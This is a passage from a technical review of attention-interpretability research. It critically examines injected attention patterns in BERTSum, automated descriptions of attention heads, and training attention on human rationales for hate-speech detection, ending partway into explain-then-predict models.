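Li and colleagues kept a pattern if at least one head's global relevance was more than three standard deviations above the average for all heads. If the average were 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.05, one head above 0.25 would be enough. That head could still spend most of its attention on something else. The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. With 144 independent scores on a bell curve, at least one would pass by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The test would also reject a pattern that half the heads followed closely, because no single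 head would stand out. It can, however, filter out a pattern that happened to appear in the five examples and nowhere else.

BERTSum's attention matrices barely changed across training runs with three random seeds. This is some evidence that the patterns are not an accident of one run, although all three runs would have started from the same pretrained BERT.

### What the injected heads compute

Li and colleagues used masked heads for the matching-token and same-sentence patterns, and fixed heads for the previous and next token. The matching-token mask restricts a token that occurs more than once to attending to its own occurrences, but lets a token that occurs only once attend to any token. How much a reader knows about this head in advance therefore depends on how repetitive the article is.

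Their equation for fixed attention does not quite describe what they meant. It passes a matrix F of zeros and ones through softmax:

head output = softmax(F) V

In a row with a single 1 and n − 1 zeros, softmax gives the chosen token a weight of only e / (e + n − 1), because the exponential of each 0 is 1. With four tokens, the weight is 0.48. With 512, the length at which they cut off articles in their main summarisation dataset, the weight is about 0.005, and each of the other 511 tokens gets about 0.002. A "previous token" head built this way would nearly average the whole article.

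The accompanying text rules out that reading. It describes each row of the fixed matrix as a one-hot vector (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere) and gives this as the reason fixing has the same effect as masking. That is true only if the final attention weights are one-hot, so the intended operation must be F V with no softmax, or a softmax over logits that are −∞ everywhere except at the chosen token.

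The masks have a similar problem. Li and colleagues write them with 1 for permitted pairs and 0 for forbidden ones, but their formula adds the mask to the logits, which requires 0 for permitted pairs and −∞ for forbidden ones. The text again describes a strict rule, under which a repeated token attends only to its own occurrences. Anyone reimplementing the method from the equations alone would get heads that only mildly favor the permitted pairs, because adding 1 to their logits doesn't block the others.

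### Small models trained with the patterns

The first experiments used small six-layer transformers, trained without BERT's pretrained layers. In the basic version, each layer had eight heads. Four heads each had one of the fixed patterns (matching-token, same-sentence, previous-token and next-token), and the other four were ordinary learned heads.

The researchers put the same four patterns in every layer and did not search for better placements. BERT's own same-sentence heads were mostly in its middle and upper layers, and its positional heads were mostly in the lower ones. The researchers therefore transferred the kinds of pattern they had found, but not their arrangement across layers.

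The patterns came from a model trained on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The researchers tested them on that dataset and on a second one from the *New York Times*, and measured the summaries with ROUGE-1:

| Small summariser | CNN/Daily Mail, no patterns | With patterns | New York Times, no patterns | With patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads per layer | 40.50 | 41.42 | 45.86 | 47.11 |
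| 12 heads per layer | 40.53 | 41.58 | 46.07 | 46.84 |
| 12 heads, with BERT's word embeddings | 40.74 | 41.49 | 46.07 | 47.02 |

Gains of about one point are substantial here. In the earlier experiments with discourse trees, all communication between the units of an article added about one point. Adding four more learned heads per layer raised the CNN/Daily Mail score by only 0.03.

An earlier version of the paper described this as a kind of distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. BERT learned its attention patterns from far more text than the summariser sees, and a person passes a few of those patterns to the summariser as rules. TinyBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT's attention weights, layer outputs and predictions, scored 41.43 on CNN/Daily Mail, against 41.49 for the model with patterns and BERT's embeddings. On the *New York Times* articles, TinyBERT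 scored higher, with 47.76 against 47.02. At least for this task, an hour of inspecting attention heads seems to have provided much of the benefit of copying BERT in detail.

The patterns also helped with topic segmentation. On WikiSection, a set of Wikipedia articles about cities, F1 rose from 0.671 to 0.727 for the model with eight heads per layer, and both precision and recall improved.

Li and colleagues claim improvements in all settings, but one of their models did worse on Wiki-727K, a collection of 727,000 Wikipedia documents on all subjects. The model had BERT's embeddings and patterns in all 12 heads of each layer, and its F1 fell from 0.511 to 0.473. The dataset's size and variety may be part of the reason, since fixed patterns also helped translation models most when data was scarce. The lack of any ordinary head may matter too, and one result isn't enough to separate the two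 explanations. The drop is unfortunate because a person could read a model's attention most completely if every head had a known pattern.

### Which patterns are responsible

The researchers also trained the model with eight heads per layer on every combination of patterns. For the summaries, they reported scores with and without trigram blocking, a rule that skips any sentence sharing a three-word sequence with a sentence already in the summary. The changes below are relative to a model with no patterns:

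| Patterns | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-1 with trigram blocking | Segmentation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.50 | 41.07 | 0.671 |
| Matching token | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.051 |
| Same sentence | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.000 |
| Previous and next token | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| Matching token and same sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.047 |
| Matching token and previous/next | +0.07 | +0.46 | +0.050 |
| Same sentence and previous/next | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.004 |
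| All | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.056 |

In the first column of results, matching-token heads alone add 0.03 and same-sentence heads alone add 0.05, but together they add 0.84. Li and colleagues suggest that the combination lets the model measure how often a sentence's words recur in the article. A matching-token head can gather information about a word's other occurrences, and a same-sentence head can then spread it across the sentence. This is a sensible guess, since older summarisation methods counted word frequencies explicitly, but the experiment doesn't check what the heads compute.

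With trigram blocking, the two patterns add 0.67 and 0.20 separately, a sum of 0.87, and 0.84 together, so the interaction between them disappears. Perhaps matching-token heads alone lead the model to favour sentences that share the article's recurring words and therefore repeat one another. Their benefit would then show only once trigram blocking removes the repetition. Whatever the reason, the apparent dependence between the two patterns comes partly from how the summary is put together after the model has scored the sentences.

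For segmentation, the matching-token pattern provides 0.051 of the total gain of 0.056. This is plausible because a change of topic usually brings a change of vocabulary, which a head that connects repeated words across a possible boundary would detect. The same-sentence and positional heads also constrain attention but did nothing for segmentation on their own, which suggests that not just any constraint would have helped. A stricter control would let each repeated word attend only to occurrences of a different repeated word, so that the mask stays equally sparse but connects words that don't match.

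### Adding readable heads to BERTSum

Fixing or masking heads in a finished model risks disrupting layers that have already adapted to them, as the experiments with averaged matrices showed. Li and colleagues avoided this by leaving BERTSum's own heads alone and adding new ones. They used Projected Attention Layers, small attention layers that run alongside the original ones. Each reduces the vectors to 256 entries, passes them through four attention heads, and expands the result to the original size. With h as the vectors entering a layer, the attention step becomes

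h_new = LayerNorm(h + SA(h) + PAL(h))

where SA is the layer's original self-attention, PAL is the added layer, and LayerNorm is the usual normalisation step. Each of the four added heads carries one of the patterns. Over BERT's 12 layers, this puts 48 readable heads next to the original 144.

Extra heads bring extra parameters, which might improve the summaries whatever their attention looks like. The researchers therefore also trained BERTSum with added heads that had no patterns:

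| Model | CNN/Daily Mail | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| BERTSum | 42.33 | 48.37 |
| With added heads, no patterns | 42.34 | 48.56 |
| With added heads and patterns | 42.58 | 48.74 |

Adding the extra heads without the patterns barely improved the results on CNN/Daily Mail, but it accounted for about half of the 0.37-point improvement on the *New York Times* articles. The patterns themselves added 0.24 and 0.18 points, respectively, much less than in the small models, as one would expect if BERT already has heads that follow similar patterns.

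This design protects accuracy well, but it does little to make BERTSum readable. All 144 original heads still compute attention as they did before, and the model scores 42.33 without the 48 new heads. Adding them raises the score by a quarter of a point, so understanding them perfectly would explain only that gain.

In *Mixture-of-Linguistic-Experts Adapters for Improving and Interpreting Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), the group again added small modules to pretrained models, this time basing the modules on linguistic structure.

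### Does this make the models more interpretable?

Li and colleagues argue that it does, using the Predictive, Descriptive, Relevant framework that Murdoch and colleagues proposed in 2019. Predictive accuracy is how well the model performs its task. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives its intended audience insight into a problem they care about.

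The results support the claim about predictive accuracy in almost every setting. For descriptive accuracy, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, Li and colleagues argue that the injected heads explicitly encode useful relationships between tokens, so a reader knows what information those heads use. The reader does know which tokens those heads can connect. If a matching-token mask prevents "photo" from attending to "minister", the weight between them in that head is zero. But half of the heads in the basic summariser are unconstrained, and "photo" can get information about "minister" through any of them, or indirectly through another "photo". Li and colleagues infer descriptive accuracy from how they built the model and do not measure it.

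Knowing exactly which connections are permitted would still leave most individual predictions unexplained. Suppose "photo" appears in two sentences of an article and the summariser picks only one of them. The mask allows the same connections in both directions, so it doesn't explain the choice. A second summariser trained with the same patterns would have identical masks for that article but might pick the other sentence.

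Their second piece of evidence is better. After training, they calculated importance scores for the new models and found that heads with patterns mostly scored higher than heads without. In BERTSum, the added heads scored about a hundred times higher with patterns than without, so the model does seem to use them. However, BERTSum almost ignored the added heads without patterns, so a score a hundred times higher may still be small. The score also combines all of a head's parameters, including those that determine what information it moves, and it concerns the average loss on a dataset. A head could be important because of its values while its attention pattern mattered much less. The parse swaps that Strubell and colleagues made in LISA came closer to showing whether the pattern itself matters.

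The case for the patterns' relevance is that researchers who work on attention found them and experiments confirmed their usefulness. The main text reports no user study or test of faithfulness, so it offers no evidence that an editor, for example, could use the matching-token heads to judge why a summary left something out. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues describe the patterns more modestly, as giving insight into a subset of the model's parameters. That seems right to me only in the sense that a reader knows which connections those heads may use.

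### Automating the search

Li and colleagues considered replacing human inspection with a program that scores a ready-made list of patterns on every attention head. But they argue that the space of possible patterns is infinite and that nobody would think of some patterns without having seen them. Later researchers have tried to automate the inspection itself.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduce MAPS, a method that works out what a head does from its parameters, without running the model on example texts. They tested it on 20 predefined operations in six language models. Its estimates correlated with what the heads produced when the models ran, and had a causal link to the models' predictions. A second procedure describes a given head without a predefined list. Human judges found its descriptions plausible for most heads,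 though their ratings don't test whether the descriptions are faithful.

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treat attention matrices as images. They trained a vision model to reconstruct matrices with half of their patches hidden, then used its internal vectors to group similar matrices from the same head. They sorted 79 million matrices from the smallest of the three code-writing models they studied, whereas Li and colleagues had looked at ten examples. The groups included familiar diagonal and vertical lines, and squares that the researchers had not seen described before. The squares did not appear when the input was random tokens, which suggests that they depend on meaningful text.

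The groups also partly indicate whether the model is right. Using only the groups, a classifier could tell correct code completions from incorrect ones 55 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Katzy and colleagues then switched off the heads that most influenced the classifier. In the best case, this produced a net gain of 271 correct answers on 2,000 completions, half of which the model had originally got right. Switching off too many heads made every answer wrong. Removing a few heads associated with correct answers could help, as could removing heads associated with errors, so a pattern that accompanies success does not necessarily contribute to it. Katzy and colleagues say that their method identifies patterns but does not explain them. Someone would still have to turn a group of images into a rule before writing it into a model.

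Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, automate that step too. They give a language model a summary of one head's strongest attention weights on several short stories and ask it to write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns an attention matrix. They then give it the function's best and worst results and have it revise the function once. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four transformers, for about $150.

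They score a program by comparing its matrix Â with the real matrix A:

IoU = Σᵢⱼ min(A[i, j], Â[i, j]) / Σᵢⱼ max(A[i, j], Â[i, j])

Every row of both matrices sums to one, so if the matrices agree on a share s of the total weight, the IoU is s / (2 − s). The main text gives an average IoU of 0.69 for GPT-2's best programs, which corresponds to agreement on about 82 per cent of the weight. An appendix gives a lower average, 0.61, which corresponds to 76 per cent. BERT, which Li and colleagues had inspected by eye, was the hardest of the four models to describe.

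The program that best matched a head was almost never the one written for it. In TinyLlama, which has 704 heads, the programs averaged an IoU of 0.28 on the heads they were meant to describe. Choosing the best match for each head from the whole collection raised the average to 0.67. The language model that wrote the programs was evidently not very good at explaining a particular head from examples, but it wrote enough different programs that one of them usually fit.

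Hayes and colleagues then replaced the computed attention weights in the trained models with the programs, starting with the best-fitting heads. They measured perplexity, which rises when a model gives less probability to the words that come next. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent after only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads were replaced, so arbitrary patterns do not work as replacements.

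Deleting the heads is a more demanding comparison, because a wrong program can do more damage than no head. In GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, programs raised perplexity less than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On question-answering tests, replacing 30 to 40 per cent of heads did not significantly reduce accuracy, but in GPT-2 deletion did about as well until roughly half the heads were removed. Hayes and colleagues suspect that many of the heads that programs fit best are attention sinks. These heads put most of their weight on the first token, so a short program can describe them almost perfectly, and the model can often do without them.

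## Training attention to match the words people marked

A program can check whether two tokens are the same word, but no simple rule identifies the words that make a post hateful. People can mark those words, and a researcher can train a head to attend to them, much as Strubell and colleagues trained one to attend to each word's grammatical parent. The head can then highlight words in posts that nobody has annotated.

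Most of this work uses HateXplain, a dataset that Mathew and colleagues published in 2021. It contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words that justified the label. Hate speech classifiers tend to give too much weight to words that name social groups, so it is useful to know which words affect their predictions.

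### A second loss

Mathew and colleagues averaged the three annotators' marks for each post and applied softmax to get target attention weights. They then trained their models to classify the posts and match those weights at the same time.

In 2022, Kim, Lee and Sohn used Masked Rationale Prediction to teach BERT about rationales without setting a target for any attention weight. They added a vector to each word to show whether people had marked it, blanked out some of those vectors, and trained BERT to fill in the missing marks. They then trained it to classify posts.

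In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) returned to training the attention weights directly. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), supervises one row of the attention matrix in one of BERT's 144 heads (head 7 of layer 8, counting both from zero). The row belongs to the classification token, which BERT adds to the start of every input. The classifier reads only the final vector at that token's position, so the row shows where the position collects information from.

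Let aᵢ be the weight that this row gives to token i. Let rᵢ be 1 if at least half of the annotators who supplied a rationale marked the token, and 0 otherwise. For a post of L tokens:

alignment loss = (1/L) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

total loss = classification loss + α × alignment loss

Eilertsen and colleagues set α to 10 and drop the second term for normal posts and posts without a rationale. After training, the model needs no human marks, and the tokens with the highest weights in the row serve as its rationale.

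### What the alignment loss rewards

The attention weights in a row sum to one, but the human marks sum to the number of words people marked. If people marked four words, the target contains four ones, which no row of attention weights can match. The loss can therefore reach zero only if people marked exactly one word.

For a post of ten tokens with four marked, some possible rows give these losses:

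| How the head divides its weight | Alignment loss |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all ten tokens | 0.330 |
| All on one marked word | 0.300 |
| 0.7 on one marked word, 0.1 on each of the other three | 0.252 |
| 0.25 on each marked word | 0.225 |

Expanding the square shows why the last row is the best possible. If k is the number of marked words and s is the share of the weight on them,

Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)² = Σᵢ aᵢ² − 2s + k

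The loss falls as s rises, so the head should put all its weight on the marked words. Once s is 1, only the sum of the squared weights can still change, and that sum is smallest when the weight is spread equally over the marked words.

Suppose one slur decides the classification and the other three marked words make no difference. A row that put all its weight on the slur would describe the model better, but its loss would be 0.300 instead of 0.225. A head that minimised this loss perfectly would reproduce the set of words people marked without showing which ones most affected the model's prediction.

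This pressure is considerable when α is 10. In the example, moving attention from an even spread over the whole post to an even spread over the marked words lowers the total loss by 1.05. For comparison, a model that gave each of the three classes the same probability would have a classification loss of 1.10.

### Results on HateXplain

Eilertsen and colleagues took their comparison figures from earlier papers and also ran their own model with α set to 0, which turns off the supervision. Macro F1 is the average F1 over the three classes. Subgroup AUC measures how well a model separates toxic from normal posts among those that mention a particular social group, where 0.5 is chance level.

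| | Plain BERT | BERT with Mathew and colleagues' supervision | Masked Rationale Prediction | SRA, α = 0 | SRA, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.682 |
| IoU F1 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.019 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 | 0.504 | 0.122 | 0.651 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.479 | not reported | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency | 0.057 | 0.160 | 0.067 | not reported | −0.013 |
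| Subgroup AUC | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.815 | 0.717 | 0.714 |

The supervision did not reduce classification performance, and the highlighted words matched the human rationales far better than before. People had marked about 94 per cent of the tokens that SRA highlighted.

SRA scored lower than plain BERT on a third plausibility measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (0.753 against 0.778). The measure shows how well a method ranks the marked words above the others, without choosing a cut-off. SRA's fourfold advantage on IoU F1 therefore can't come from a better ranking. The even spread that the loss rewards probably makes it easier to separate the highlighted words from the rest, whereas unsupervised weights decline gradually.

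SRA scores lower than plain BERT on subgroup AUC. Eilertsen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between explainability and fairness, but their model scored 0.717 without attention supervision, so nearly all of the gap comes from other differences between their model and the published one. Those differences also account for most of the fairness gain they count in SRA's favour, on a measure of how well a model catches toxic posts that mention social groups. SRA scored 0.835 on that measure and plain BERT 0.757, but their model scored 0.817 without attention supervision.

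They also claim that SRA's explanations are more faithful, but the results do not establish this. Compared with plain BERT, sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.447 to 0.417. The words SRA highlighted were enough to support its prediction, but removing them reduced the model's confidence less than removing plain BERT's highlighted words did. Without faithfulness scores for their own unsupervised model, we also cannot tell how much of either change came from the supervision.

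On HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments in Portuguese, the comprehensiveness result is worse. SRA scored 0.454, while two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, scored 0.909 and 0.846 on the same type of model in an earlier paper. SRA did better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with −0.036 against 0.024 and 0.022. The post-hoc explanations were thus far ahead on one of the two measures chosen by Eilertsen and colleagues, who warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model decides.

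Another weakness of erasure tests here is that they measure whether the highlighted words affect the model's prediction, not whether the supervised head does. Slurs presumably affect the predictions of almost any hate speech classifier, so a head that reliably attended to them could score well even if later layers made no use of its output.

Two of the paper's examples suggest that the words annotators highlighted can differ from the basis for the model's prediction. In the first, the post is "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". SRA puts 0.84 of its weight on "hate" and "all", which annotators had marked, while the unsupervised head attends most to "you", "go" and "back". Eilertsen and colleagues call those words structural, but telling someone to go back where they came from is arguably the hostile part of the post.

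The second post uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. SRA correctly classified it as non-offensive, but the supervised head still put 99 per cent of its weight on the slur. This weighting makes little sense as an explanation of the prediction, though it is a sensible guess at which word an annotator would mark in an offensive post. The head's training targets came only from offensive and hateful posts.

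The choice of head hardly mattered either. Eilertsen and colleagues tried all twelve heads of layer 8, and IoU F1 stayed between 0.528 and 0.551. Supervising the average of a layer's heads gave similar results in every layer from 6 to 11. They present this as robustness. It also means researchers can retrain any of these heads to highlight the marked words while the model classifies about as well as before, as one would expect if the model did not depend on any particular head.

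### When annotators disagree

Majority voting hides how much people disagree about the evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 on HateXplain's rationales and 0.42 on its labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the Portuguese dataset, where two experts annotated each comment, agreement was 0.62 on the rationales and 0.75 on the labels.

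In one English post, the three annotators marked six, eight and five words. Four words had marks from all three annotators, six from at least two, and nine from at least one. The annotator who marked eight was the only one to include "idiot" and the only one to call the post offensive instead of hateful. Differences in the marked words can therefore reflect different views of what is wrong with the post.

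The words marked by different HateXplain annotators seem to overlap by 0.35 on average, measured as intersection over union (IoU). IoU F1 counts a match only above 0.5, so a typical pair of annotators would not match each other. A high score against the majority vote shows agreement with a set of words that may not be the exact set any single annotator chose.

Muscato and colleagues retrained SRA and Masked Rationale Prediction on several other targets. The union target includes every word that any annotator marked. Soft targets give each word the fraction of annotators who marked it, so in the example above "idiot" gets 1/3 and the words that all three people marked get 1. After scaling to sum to one, these become about 0.05 and 0.16. Attention weights can match such a target exactly, and unlike a majority vote, it ranks the marked words. But the ranking reflects how many people marked each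 word, which may not match how much the model uses it.

These are their results for SRA:

| Training target | English macro F1 | English IoU F1 | English comprehensiveness | Portuguese IoU F1 | Portuguese comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.682 | 0.539 | 0.417 | 0.716 | 0.454 |
| Union | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.321 | 0.259 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.268 |
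| Soft, KL divergence | 0.673 | 0.530 | 0.406 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Soft, "soft loss" | 0.678 | 0.372 | 0.332 | 0.105 | 0.142 |

The soft models also learned from soft labels, which record how the annotators disagreed about the class. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better. That holds for some measures, such as the ranking of words in English, where the KL version scored 0.798 and majority voting scored 0.753. But in Portuguese, majority voting did clearly better on the measures in the table.

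The two soft rows are also hard to reconcile. If "soft loss" means soft cross-entropy, as seems likely, it differs from KL divergence only by a constant factor and a term that training does not affect. The two models should then be nearly identical, but their IoU F1 scores differ by 0.16 in English and 0.32 in Portuguese. Either the implementations differ in some other way or results vary a lot between runs. Muscato and colleagues used only one random seed, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

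The random target produced the highest English IoU F1, 0.557, even though this metric is meant to measure agreement with people. The score is hard to interpret without knowing where the random words came from, and the paper describes them only as "tokens randomly sampled". If they were sampled from words that at least one annotator had marked, the target was a noisier version of the human rationale, and a good score would be unsurprising given how much the annotators disagree.

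If the sample came from the whole post, training would have carried no information about human judgement. A head could not have predicted which words were sampled, so it could have done no better than spread its weight roughly evenly. Highlighting everything would produce a match only if people had marked more than half the post. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) puts the average marked share of a HateXplain post at 19 per cent. The first reading is therefore more likely, and it also fits the Portuguese results, where the random and union targets scored about the same.

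The lead over majority voting is small in any case. The majority row repeats explanation scores that Eilertsen and colleagues averaged over five runs, while the random row comes from a single run. It is also unclear how IoU F1 was calculated. Muscato and colleagues give the formula 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is algebraically equal to token F1, but their table reports different values for the two. They probably used the usual threshold of 0.5 instead. Still, the random result shows that a model can reach an IoU F1 of around 0.55 in English without training on the majority rationale it is scored against.

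Disagreement affects the labels as well. Two researchers reviewed 597 test posts that SRA had apparently misclassified and judged the human label problematic for 335. Eilertsen and colleagues report that macro F1 rises from 0.682 to 0.796 without those posts. Some of the labels may well be wrong, but removing only posts that a model got wrong will always raise its score. A fair check would also have reviewed the posts that SRA got right.

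### Other tasks and other constraints

Kamp and colleagues tested whether training attention on rationales helps classification in general. They used 14 task versions from six datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, hate speech, inference between sentences, and whether a sentence mentions a person. They trained four models on each version, three times with a loss that pulled the last layer's attention toward the words people had marked and three times without it.

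Kamp and colleagues counted consistent improvements from supervision in only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task, five of which involved BERT. In six other combinations, the whole confidence interval was below the unsupervised score. They acknowledge that three runs are too few for reliable intervals, but the supervision clearly has no general benefit.

BERT improved most at recognising arguments on topics it had not seen in training, where its F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its score of about 0.82 on familiar topics. Training on the marked words may have made BERT rely less on vocabulary tied to particular topics. However, the same supervision lowered the average score of the other three models on unfamiliar topics.

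Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the words that HateXplain's annotators marked. They recommend the union over the intersection because it generally improved F1 by a larger factor, 1.22 against 1.14 for the ModernBERT model. But ModernBERT trained without rationales scored 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison, although the posts and labels were the same. Multiplying these baselines by the improvement factors gives final scores of about 0.61 for the union and 0.62 for the intersection. The union's larger factor therefore seems to come from weaker baseline runs.

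Their sufficiency results are more directly relevant to explanation. If training had made the models rely on the marked words, deleting all the other words should have changed the models' predictions less than before. They checked this in two models, BERT and Pythia, and the average change moved further from zero or became more variable.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared human marks with kinds of guidance that take less work to produce. They used a bi-LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. All information about individual words passes through that layer, which makes the network a simpler case than a transformer. They worked on HateXplain, restaurant reviews, and e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence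 follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

The first method penalises high entropy in the attention weights, which concentrates them on fewer words. The second trains the weights to match a rough guess, based on parts of speech, at which words people would mark, since nouns, verbs and adjectives make up 73 per cent of the words people marked in e-SNLI. The third trains the weights to match the words people marked.

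For the third method, training the softmax weights directly did not work. Nguyen and colleagues instead passed each attention logit through a sigmoid, which gives every word its own score between 0 and 1. They trained those scores to overlap with the human marks, while the model continued to use the softmax weights for its predictions. This avoids the conflict between weights that sum to one and marks that do not, but it loosens the connection between the two. Logits of 4 and 8 both give sigmoid scores above 0.98, so both words count as marked, while softmax gives the second word 55 times the weight of the first. (Their printed loss is the overlap itself, which training would drive to zero. They must have meant one minus the overlap.)

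Human supervision made attention more plausible on all three datasets. It also lowered classification performance on e-SNLI, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the annotation instructions. Annotators often left out words that appeared in both sentences, although a model may need those words to compare the sentences. Guessing the important words from their part of speech barely helped on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another.

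The entropy penalty improved plausibility at low settings but was easy to overdo. Sparse attention is easier to read, but the remaining words may not make sense to a person. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes two children on a rug with some wooden bricks, and the second says that two children are on a rug. At a high setting, the attention narrowed to "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second. The F-score for the task also dropped at that setting, from 0.815 to about 0.793.

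Adding more bi-LSTM layers below the attention made it less plausible under all three methods, even though classification improved. Nguyen and colleagues therefore doubt that attention in deep transformers would be plausible. SRA's results are evidence against that as a general claim, since supervising attention in BERT's upper layers produced close agreement with human marks.

### Learning to read attention instead of changing it

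Another way to use human rationales is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to interpret its attention. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) does this with ExpNet, a network with only 417 trainable parameters. For each token, ExpNet takes two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, 24 in total. One weight measures how much the classification token attends to that token, and the other measures how much that token attends to the classification token. ExpNet then outputs the probability that a person would mark the token.

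BERT stays frozen, so its accuracy cannot change. But the explanation comes from a separate procedure, which makes it post-hoc even though it uses BERT's internal attention.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. On HateXplain, it reached a token F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best standard explanation method tested. On sentiment, the scores were 0.398 and 0.350. On CoLA, where people marked the words that make a sentence ungrammatical, they were 0.468 and 0.356, but choosing words at random scored 0.387. The standard methods had to mark 15 tokens in every CoLA sentence, or all the tokens if the sentence was shorter. ExpNet had no fixed number to mark, which may explain some of its advantage.

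Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, produced the training rationales for sentiment and CoLA, so the version of ExpNet that Mihaila tested on HateXplain did not learn directly from human rationales. HateXplain's human marks still influenced it indirectly, because Mihaila chose the language model and developed the prompts partly by comparing Claude's highlights with those marks.

Mihaila evaluates only plausibility, arguing that erasure tests are unreliable and that agreement with people is a more principled standard where the stakes are high. One of the paper's own results shows the danger of this choice, because the most plausible explanations on HateXplain came from attention weights that had no influence on the output. ExpNet scored highest there, at 0.503, when it used only the weights with which tokens attend to the classification token. In BERT's last layer, those weights affect only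 the final vectors at the tokens' own positions, which the classifier doesn't use, so replacing them all with random numbers would not change a single prediction.

### What supervising one head leaves free

SRA supervises a head that can affect the prediction, but its loss doesn't ensure that the head does. The alignment loss depends only on the head's queries and keys and on the layers below. The head's values, the matrix that adds its output to the residual stream, and the three layers above learn only from the classification loss. If the values at the marked words were close to zero, the head would contribute almost nothing, but the alignment loss would be the same.

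SRA also leaves most of the attention unsupervised. For a post of 30 tokens, BERT's 144 heads produce 4,320 rows of weights, and SRA trains one of them. As in the summariser with matching-token masks, information from unmarked words can bypass the constrained head, or reach it through a marked word whose representation already contains it from an earlier layer.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested whether models use this freedom in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a transformer to classify the sentiment of short film reviews while also training the average attention of its top layer to match human rationales. They then scored each word's importance with several methods not used in training. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace where information could have come from. Input × gradient multiplies each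 word's vector by the gradient of the output, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to that vector. ALTI and DecompX follow each word's contribution through the whole network.

The first five rows below show how well each method's scores ranked the human-marked words above the rest, where 50 is chance. The last row shows how well the model classified new reviews from the same dataset.

| | No supervision | Top-layer attention supervised | Rollout forced to match |
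|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Sentiment macro F1 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |

In the middle column, the supervised attention matches the words people marked much better than before, but the scores for three of the other four methods hardly change and ALTI's rises only slightly. Attention in the lower layers did not become more plausible. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the extra loss at the top but still relied on much the same words as before.

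The supervised models did somewhat better on reviews from other sources. On one set of longer film reviews, average F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 over 15 runs. The other methods showed little sign that the models relied more on the marked words, which is how earlier researchers had explained such gains. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly. Attention supervision can therefore make a classifier more dependable without making its attention a better explanation.

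The right-hand column shows the results when Ferreira and colleagues required attention rollout, which covers every layer, to stay close to the human rationales throughout training. All five methods then agreed better with people, which suggests that the model really had shifted toward the marked words. But classification performance fell by 3 points on the original dataset and by 1.4 on the longer film reviews. Applying the same requirement to input × gradient reduced F1 on the longer reviews from 91.0 to 75.8. These models evidently need more than the words people mark as evidence. Supervising a single layer hid this because the rest of the network could still use the other words.

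## Selecting the evidence first and predicting only from it

Ferreira and colleagues showed that a classifier with supervised attention can still rely on words its attention does not highlight. In a stricter design, explain-then-predict, a selector chooses part of the input and a predictor receives only that part. If the design works as intended, two inputs with the same selection must get the same prediction.

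### A selector and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a model before transformers existed, out of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Their selector reads a whole review and gives each word a probability of being kept. A random draw then settles which words stay, and the predictor estimates the review's rating from those words. Nobody marks rationales for training. Both networks learn together by minimising one cost:

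cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

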